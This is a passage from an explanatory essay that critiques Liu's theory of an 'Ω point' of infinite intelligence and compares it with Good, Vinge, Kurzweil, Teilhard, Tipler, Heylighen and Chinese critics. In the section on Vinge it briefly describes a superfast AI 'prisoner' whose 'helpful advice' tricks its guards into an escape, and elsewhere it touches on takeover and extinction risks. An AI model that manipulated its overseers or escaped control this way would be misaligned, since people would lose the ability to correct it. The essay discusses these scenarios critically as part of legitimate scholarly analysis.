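Omniscience also faces logical objections that would remain even with unlimited energy. The philosopher Patrick Grim argued in the 1980s that there is no set of all truths. His argument uses Georg Cantor's theorem that any set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. A set of three truths, for example, has eight subsets. For each subset, there is a separate truth about whether some chosen truth belongs to it. A set of all truths would therefore have to contain more truths than it has members, which is a contradiction. If omniscience means knowing the complete set of truths, nothing can be omniscient.

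Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, replied that omniscience does not require such a set, only that the omniscient being knows each truth. Grim doubted that one can talk about all truths at once without running into the same problem. Plantinga's reply seems reasonable for a God whose knowledge is not a collection of items. It fits Liu's theory less well, because *From Observer to Agent* describes what an agent knows as an "information set".

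Another difficulty is that prediction has limits. Liu's group names Laplace's demon, which can calculate the whole future, as an example of the Ω point. But David Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved limits on any physical device that observes, predicts or remembers, whatever the laws of physics are. For example, suppose a machine has to announce whether a lamp will be on or off at noon, and someone has wired the lamp to do the opposite of what the machine announces. The machine will be wrong however much it knows. Greater ability does not remove such limits, since *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) finds that they hold even for devices more powerful than any ordinary computer, and even in a deterministic universe.

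A defender of Liu could answer that these theorems are about devices inside a universe. At the Ω point the agent is the whole universe, so there is no one else to wire up the lamp. But then it is unclear what the agent's knowledge consists of. Every fact about our universe already holds somewhere in it, and no one would call the universe omniscient for that reason. The defender could instead accept a few exceptions, such as facts that depend on the agent's own announcements, so that the agent would know an enormous amount but not everything.

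The classic problem for omnipotence is the paradox of the stone. Can an omnipotent being make a stone so heavy that it cannot lift it? Either answer means there is something the being cannot do, whether that is lifting the stone or making it. The usual reply draws on Thomas Aquinas, who held that omnipotence is the power to do whatever is logically possible. "A stone that an omnipotent being cannot lift" is a contradiction, like a square circle, so being unable to make one is not a lack of power.

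Liu and his co-authors need this reply because *From Observer to Agent* says that a universe at the Ω point contains no uncertainty "unless self-imposed by the universe". An omniscient being that makes something uncertain to itself stops being omniscient, just as an omnipotent being that makes a stone it cannot lift stops being omnipotent. Either the being can give up its omniscience, in which case the Ω point need not be permanent, or there is something it cannot do.

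### One scale or many

The argument also assumes that intelligence can increase without end. Kelly denied this, arguing that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking that cannot be ranked from lower to higher. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but this does not place it above people. He also found no evidence that intelligence has an infinite scale, and asked how anyone knows that humans are not already at the maximum.

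That last suggestion now looks wrong. In October 2026, Scott Aaronson reported that an AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which specialists had failed to do for years, so human mathematicians were not at the maximum in at least one kind of thinking. Kelly's argument for a limit is also weak, because it relies on the claim that every other physical quantity is finite, and no one knows whether space is finite.

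His objection to the ladder has held up better. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They argue that any way of weighting the many possible goals and environments to get a single number is arbitrary. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman performance on some tasks with mistakes that few people would make. They also point out that no finite entity could achieve every goal in every environment.

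Liu's AI IQ illustrates the problem with weights, which is that changing them can reverse a ranking even when the systems stay the same. Suppose system A scores 90 on input, output and mastery and 40 on creation, while system B scores 50 on the first three and 70 on creation. With the 2014 weight of 60% on creation, B scores higher, by 62 to 60. With the 2024 weight of 42%, A scores higher, by 69 to 58.4.

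The Ω point avoids this difficulty because a system that is better than all others at everything ranks first however the abilities are weighted. But this works only if the list of abilities is complete and a system can improve at all of them together. Kelly doubted the second condition, since engineers usually have to give up some performance on one task to gain it on another. A rising total score does not show that these trade-offs have gone away.

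### Do the two gravities explain anything?

Liu's later theory adds two "gravities" to explain why agents would reach the endpoint. But his group defines them only by the movement they are meant to explain, and the evidence for them is that some agents rise and others decline. Saying that an agent rose because Ω gravity was stronger therefore only repeats that it rose. With Newton's theory, by contrast, one can use the Earth's mass and radius to predict how fast a dropped stone will fall.

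Liu's group inferred the forces from the existence of two extreme states, but this does not follow either. A bank balance can fall to zero or grow without limit because of wages, rent and so on, without a force of poverty or a force of wealth. The growth of human knowledge likewise has familiar causes, such as writing, printing and schools, and it is unclear what Ω gravity would add to them.

The animal examples also mostly concern whether a species survives, not how well it processes information. The dinosaurs that died out 66 million years ago had not been getting steadily less intelligent, and a fall in the number of pandas does not make each panda less intelligent. Conservationists moved the giant panda from "endangered" to "vulnerable" in 2016, which by this reasoning would mean that α gravity had weakened, but the protection of its forests is a better explanation. The long survival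 of sharks is little evidence of how their abilities have changed. Only the human example is about knowledge, and much of the growth in human knowledge took place in libraries and institutions, not in individual brains.

Liu's group concedes much of this. In *Flight Model*, they acknowledge that there is "no direct evidence" of anything natural or artificial at the Ω point, and they describe the two gravities as theoretical predictions that research still needs to confirm. They nonetheless treat the animals as signs that the forces are real. To test the idea, they would have to find some property of an agent that they could measure in advance and use to predict whether the agent will rise or decline.

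### The endpoint as an ideal limit

On the most favourable reading, the Ω point is a reference for ranking finite systems rather than a forecast. It could serve that purpose even if nothing ever reaches it and no force leads there. *Flight Model* calls the Ω point a "theoretical limit", and *From Observer to Agent* calls omniscient systems "idealized". Science has many useful ideals of this kind. For example, physicists measure temperature from absolute zero, although no one can cool an object all the way to it.

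On this reading, one system is closer to the ideal than another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. A smartphone ranks above a pocket calculator, but a squirrel and a chess program can't be ranked because each is better at something. This ordering needs no arbitrary weights and no assumption about the future of the universe. The paradoxes don't undermine it either, if the ideal means only "better and better" and not an actual being that knows all truths.

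It is harder to say how close a system is to the Ω point. Abilities of 10 and 1,000 are both infinitely far from infinity. In *From Observer to Agent*, Liu and his co-authors use a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for infinity. A formula such as x/(1 + x) would fit their abilities onto this scale, turning 9 into 0.9 and 99 into 0.99. But other formulas would keep the same order and give very different distances, so only the order is meaningful. That order comes from comparing finite systems with one another and doesn't depend on the Ω point.

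## How does Liu's endpoint compare with the singularity and the Omega Point?

Others had predicted before Liu and his colleagues that intelligence would grow into something godlike. The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. The Omega Point is a final convergence of consciousness. The three ideas differ on what drives the change, who or what reaches the endpoint, when this happens, whether the endpoint is finite, and what it means for human values and safety.

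### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good described the basic mechanism of a singularity before it had that name. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that once a machine is capable enough, people can use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology.

Good made the argument more precise in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did.

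In Good's argument, intelligence grows because each machine's ability helps to produce the next machine, and observers can check how much of the design work machines do. Liu's argument relies only on accumulation or an unmeasured force. Good's argument doesn't prove that growth has no limit, since each improvement could be smaller than the last. But it requires only a machine far more intelligent than people, and that machine's intelligence can be finite.

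He also saw early on that the machine's aims would matter. In 1959 he wrote that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving people. In 1965 he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Ray Kurzweil later quoted this passage without the condition.

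### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known form. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and compared the coming change to the appearance of humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Minds that did this faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals.

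Vinge listed four routes to the singularity: computers that "wake up", networks that wake up together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The second closely resembles Liu's later Internet brain. Vinge thought that the Internet, as a combined tool of people and machines, might bring about the singularity first.

Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, hardware might level off before it matched the brain, and progress would stop at a comfortable level. Liu's 2017 argument includes no comparable observation that would count against it.

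Vinge's singularity is a transition with a proposed date, so the forecast is wrong if that date passes without it. Liu's endpoint is a limit as time approaches infinity, and failing to reach it by any given year would not refute the claim.

Vinge also distinguished speed from depth of thought. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs very fast, while "strong superhumanity" is a different kind of mind. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Liu's group doesn't make this distinction. Under the bit rates used in *Flight Model*, a dog's mind running a million times faster would score a million times higher and move towards the Ω point.

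Vinge thought speed alone would make a mind dangerous. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. Five years of planning would take the prisoner less than three minutes on the guards' clocks, and Vinge expected the prisoner's "helpful advice" to lead to an escape. He also thought that strict built-in rules would make a machine less capable, so competitors would prefer machines without them. He considered human extinction possible, but he also imagined a world full of "benevolent gods".

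Those gods would be finite. Vinge endorsed Freeman Dyson's description of God as mind that has grown beyond human comprehension, so whether a being counts as a god depends on the observer. A being could meet this standard and still be ignorant of almost everything.

### Kurzweil's waking universe

Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, extended the singularity to the whole cosmos. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he divided history into six stages according to where information resides:

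1. atoms and molecules
2. DNA
3. brains
4. technology
5. a merger of technology with human intelligence
6. the universe, as intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter and energy to compute

Each of Kurzweil's stages uses the results of the one before. The singularity begins with the fifth, and in *The Singularity Is Nearer* he still dates it to 2045. He attributes this progression to the law of accelerating returns, under which evolution, including that of technology, speeds up because each advance supplies better tools for the next. He expects people to merge with machines rather than lose to them.

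Kurzweil explained the word "singularity" with the function y = 1/x, which grows past every limit as x approaches zero, but the growth he predicted never becomes infinite. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches about 10^30 after a century and is still finite at every later date. By contrast, 1/(100 − t), with t in years, is only 1 after 99 years and 10 after 99.9 years, but it has no finite value at year 100. Kurzweil acknowledged that growth rates would stay finite and that the growth would only look vertical to unenhanced people.

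Unlike grade six, the Ω point can't follow the doubling curve, because it requires abilities that are already infinite. Kurzweil distinguished the ideal from the forecast. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he called God an ideal of infinite intelligence, creativity, beauty and love, which evolution approaches but never reaches. Cabinet magazine (2017) also noted that his list of divine attributes includes "infinite love", which is not among Liu's five abilities.

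In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess objected to Kurzweil's forecast, arguing that every exponential process in the real world eventually exhausts or disrupts itself. He also questioned an assumption he found in Hegel and Teilhard as well, that the cosmos develops towards a set goal as an acorn grows into an oak. This second objection also applies to Liu's Ω law of 2020, but less to his later theory, in which agents can also decline. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, the intelligence that Kurzweil expects to fill the universe in his sixth epoch could reach only part of it.

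Kurzweil wrote that the singularity would increase people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations, and that its outcome was therefore still undecided.

### Teilhard's Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin set out the Omega Point in *The Phenomenon of Man*. The Catholic Church had not allowed him to publish the book, so it appeared after his death, in 1955. According to his law of complexity-consciousness, matter becomes more conscious as it becomes more complex. He thought evolution had produced a layer of life around the Earth, the biosphere, and was now producing a layer of thought, the noosphere. He expected people's minds to converge as they communicated more. In a passage quoted in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2012), he imagined the Earth enclosed in "a single thinking envelope".

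Teilhard explained this movement with two kinds of energy. "Tangential" energy links a thing to others at its own level and is roughly what physicists study. "Radial" energy draws it towards greater complexity and consciousness. Love is the form of this energy that unites people. The process ends at Omega, though Teilhard gave no date for this. He believed Omega already existed and attracted the world towards itself, and he identified it with Christ, whom the Book of Revelation calls "Alpha and Omega".

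The Nobel-winning biologist Peter Medawar reviewed the English translation in the journal *Mind* in 1961. He dismissed most of the book as nonsense, and wrote that only Teilhard's self-deception excused him from a charge of dishonesty. More usefully, he objected that Teilhard used words with exact scientific meanings, such as "energy", as metaphors but still drew conclusions from them. Medawar allowed that radial energy might correspond to information as engineers measure it, but he denied that the amount of information could be equated with the degree of consciousness.

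Medawar's complaint about borrowed words also applies to Ω gravity, which is named after a physical force but has no known strength or source. His complaint about consciousness applies less well to Liu, because Liu's group equates consciousness with control rather than with a quantity of information. Using the bit as a unit also improves on Teilhard, although no one has used it to measure how far an agent is from the Ω point.

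In *From Observer to Agent*, Liu's group says only that the name Ω point "aligns with the similar concept" of Teilhard. This does not show that Liu derived his theory from Teilhard's.

The forces are also similar. In the same paper, Liu's group describes Ω gravity as driving "connection and integration" between agents as well as their ascent to higher intelligence. This resembles Teilhard's radial energy, but without love. Teilhard thought that love unites people without dissolving them, and that this union makes each person more fully a person. At Liu's Ω point, one agent expands to fill the universe, leaving no others for it to love.

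Liu also leaves out Christ. God appears in his papers as an example of unlimited ability, alongside Laplace's demon, rather than as someone who acts in history or cares about people. This makes his theory easier for readers of other religions or none to accept, but removes Teilhard's reason for expecting the end to be good. Teilhard's own hope was qualified, because he thought that evil might grow along with good and that part of humanity might refuse the final union.

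### Tipler's collapsing universe

Frank Tipler, an American physicist, tried to derive the Omega Point from physics. He developed the idea in the 1980s, partly with the cosmologist John Barrow, and presented it most fully in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). His version requires a universe that stops expanding and collapses. Life spreads through it in time to steer the collapse so that space shrinks faster in some directions than in others. The resulting temperature differences supply energy that grows without limit as the universe shrinks.

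A finite time can then contain infinitely many thoughts. If the first takes half an hour, the second a quarter of an hour, the third an eighth and so on, they all fit into one hour. Faster thought needs more energy, which the collapse provides. Tipler's scheme needs infinite energy but only finite time, the reverse of Dyson's scheme for endless thought.

Tipler's Omega Point is the final boundary of this universe, and he identified it with God. The amount of computation done is finite at every moment before the boundary, as in Liu's grade six, and is infinite only in the limit, which is not a moment anyone could experience. Tipler also went much further than Liu by arguing that the beings of the last era would resurrect everyone who had ever lived, in the form of computer simulations, since this would take a vanishingly small share of their resources.

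The cosmologist George Ellis called the book a "masterpiece of pseudoscience" in *Nature*. A more specific problem appeared in 1998, when astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If this continues, the universe will not collapse.

Tipler replied that life would stop the acceleration. In his later work, he proposed that future civilisations would convert ordinary matter into energy on a vast scale. This would change the state of the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, and cancel the energy of empty space that he thought was causing the acceleration. Gravity could then pull the universe back together. He also argued that known physical laws require this collapse, because otherwise black holes would destroy information.

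No one has shown that the annihilation of matter has this effect on empty space, and most physicists do not think that preserving information requires the universe to collapse. The plan also requires life to act throughout a universe whose distant parts are moving out of reach. Still, Tipler's theory requires a particular kind of universe, so astronomers could find evidence against it. Liu's Ω point does not depend on a particular cosmology, so it gains no support from one.

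### The global brain

Liu's ideas most closely resemble those of Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher on complex systems. Heylighen defines the global brain as the intelligent network formed by all people and their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. No person, organisation or machine controls it, and its intelligence comes from the interaction of its parts. Liu's Internet brain has the same components, but Liu matches them to specific parts of a nervous system.

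The hope of omniscience through a network is older than either model. Heylighen quotes Paul Otlet, a Belgian pioneer of information science, who wrote in 1935 that people would no longer need documents if they became part of a being as omniscient as God. As a lesser goal, Otlet proposed a machine that would record everything in the universe as it happened and let anyone read it on a screen at home.

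Heylighen made a similar move from the absolute to the practical in his essay "Return to Eden?" (2015). He argued that a networked superintelligence would acquire workable versions of four divine attributes:

- **Omniscience:** it would know everything needed to solve people's problems.
- **Omnipresence:** it would be available anywhere at any time.
- **Omnipotence:** it could supply any product or service in the most efficient way.
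- **Omnibenevolence:** it would aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

These definitions avoid the paradoxes of true omniscience and omnipotence, because a system can know how to cure a disease without knowing every truth. They also make the forecast easier to test. Heylighen expected the four abilities within a few decades, and warned of failures that spread through connected systems, ideas that detach people from reality, the loss of human skills and a backlash against rapid change. His ideas resemble Liu's, but there is no documented influence in either direction.

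The fourth attribute has no counterpart in Liu's conditions. His five abilities measure how well an agent can pursue "any given goal", not which goal it has. A system whose goal was to cure every disease could therefore have the same five scores as one whose goal was to spread them, even at the Ω point, where every score is infinite.

Grade five came closest to setting a condition about values, because it required a system to be able to apply its innovations to human development. Liu's later theory dropped the grades, including this requirement. Its only bad outcome is the loss of abilities as an agent moves towards the α point, so it doesn't cover harm done by an agent whose abilities are growing.

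Even if an omniscient being knew what is good, it might not want it, just as a fraudster can understand exactly how much a victim will suffer and go ahead anyway. Its benevolence therefore needs a separate argument. A network made of people would not necessarily be benevolent either. Heylighen recounts how a Roman consul told rebellious commoners that the hands should not rise up against the rest of the body. A body can thrive while some of its cells die, so a healthy global brain might still treat some people badly.

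Robert Logan and Adriana Braga argue more broadly, in *AI and the Singularity* (2020), that believers in the singularity leave purpose, morality and wisdom out of their idea of intelligence. This is unfair to Good, who asked about the machine's aims in 1959, but Liu's five abilities do leave these out.

| Theory | What drives it | Who or what arrives | When | Is the end finite? | Values and risk |
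|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Machines design better machines | An ultraintelligent machine | Twentieth century | Yes | Utopia or extermination; machines should serve people |
| Vinge | Better hardware, then superhuman minds | Machines, networks or enhanced people | 2005–2030 | Yes | Extinction possible; control unlikely |
| Kurzweil | Accelerating returns | People merged with machines | 2045; the universe later | Yes, at every date | Approaches infinite love; also amplifies destruction |
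| Teilhard | Radial energy and love | United persons, in Christ | No date | No; Omega is divine | Love is central; some may refuse |
| Tipler | Energy from cosmic collapse | Life throughout the universe | The end of a collapsing universe | Infinite only in the limit | Resurrection of the dead |
| Heylighen | Growing connections | A network of people and machines | Within decades of 2015 | Yes | Benevolent, with dangers on the way |
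| Liu | Accumulation; later, Ω gravity | Unspecified systems; later, a single agent | No date | Grade six is finite at every date; the Ω point is infinite | No term for values; decline is possible |

### The debate in China

Chinese readers were already arguing about godlike AI before Liu published grade six. In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban wrote a long essay on superintelligence that drew heavily on Kurzweil, and a Chinese translation spread on the messaging service WeChat the following month. Urban compared the creation of a superintelligence to an almighty god arriving on Earth, and asked whether that god would be benevolent, a quality for which Liu's definition has no term.

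William Wang, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, replied in the magazine of the China Computer Federation, the country's main computing society. His article, *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory", 2015), argued that the singularity is not a scientific theory because it has no exact mathematical statement, testable measure or repeatable experiment behind it. Wang also attacked Kurzweil's record as a scientist and his sale of longevity supplements, but these criticisms have no bearing on whether the forecast is true.

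Wang told readers that they had no need at all to worry about AI, citing poor machine translation and speech recognition. Progress since then has made that evidence out of date, and even in 2015 the failings of existing products were weak evidence about later ones. His demand for a testable measure has held up better. Liu and Shi attempted to provide one with their AI IQ, also published in 2015, though it could not identify a grade-six system. Wang does not mention Liu, and no known source shows that Urban's essay influenced Liu's comparison with God.

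The article *基于ChatGPT的人工智能奇点论反思* ("Rethinking the Singularity Theory of AI Based on ChatGPT") raises a different objection, that the singularity's supporters mistake a machine's automatic operation for autonomy. Liu makes much the same distinction when he separates systems that control themselves from systems that people control. On this point, he is closer to the singularity's critics than to Vinge.

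Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, questioned the idea of a single path to superintelligence. Yang (2025), in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, rejects the view that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are stages of one continuous development. He compares that development to a rock with cracks that have not yet split it, and identifies three ruptures:

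- **Technological:** AI changes from a tool into an agent.
- **Philosophical:** a superintelligence becomes a knower in its own right, with knowledge that does not come from human bodily experience.
- **Ontological:** its arrival changes what it means for people to exist, possibly by ending their existence.

Yang's criticism is relevant to both of Liu's schemes, although he aims it at other classifications. The seven grades contain sharp breaks, such as the step from no creation to some, but grade six differs from grade five only by further growth in the same abilities. The later theory has a single class of "finite agents", which would include any finite superintelligence, and this is much closer to the continuum that Yang rejects.

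The two views are compatible if one describes an AI's abilities and the other its role. An AI's abilities could grow smoothly while its role changed abruptly from tool to independent agent, just as water warms gradually and then turns to steam. Yang's argument therefore does not refute a continuous scale of ability, but it does show that people can't use a system's position on that scale to decide how they should treat it or whether they should trust it.

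Yang describes the arrival of superintelligence as a "leap of being", a phrase modelled on the "leap of faith" associated with the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. He suggests that people may have no choice but to trust a superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God when asked to sacrifice his son. This is troubling because Abraham believed that God was good, and superior intelligence alone gives people no reason to believe that of a machine.
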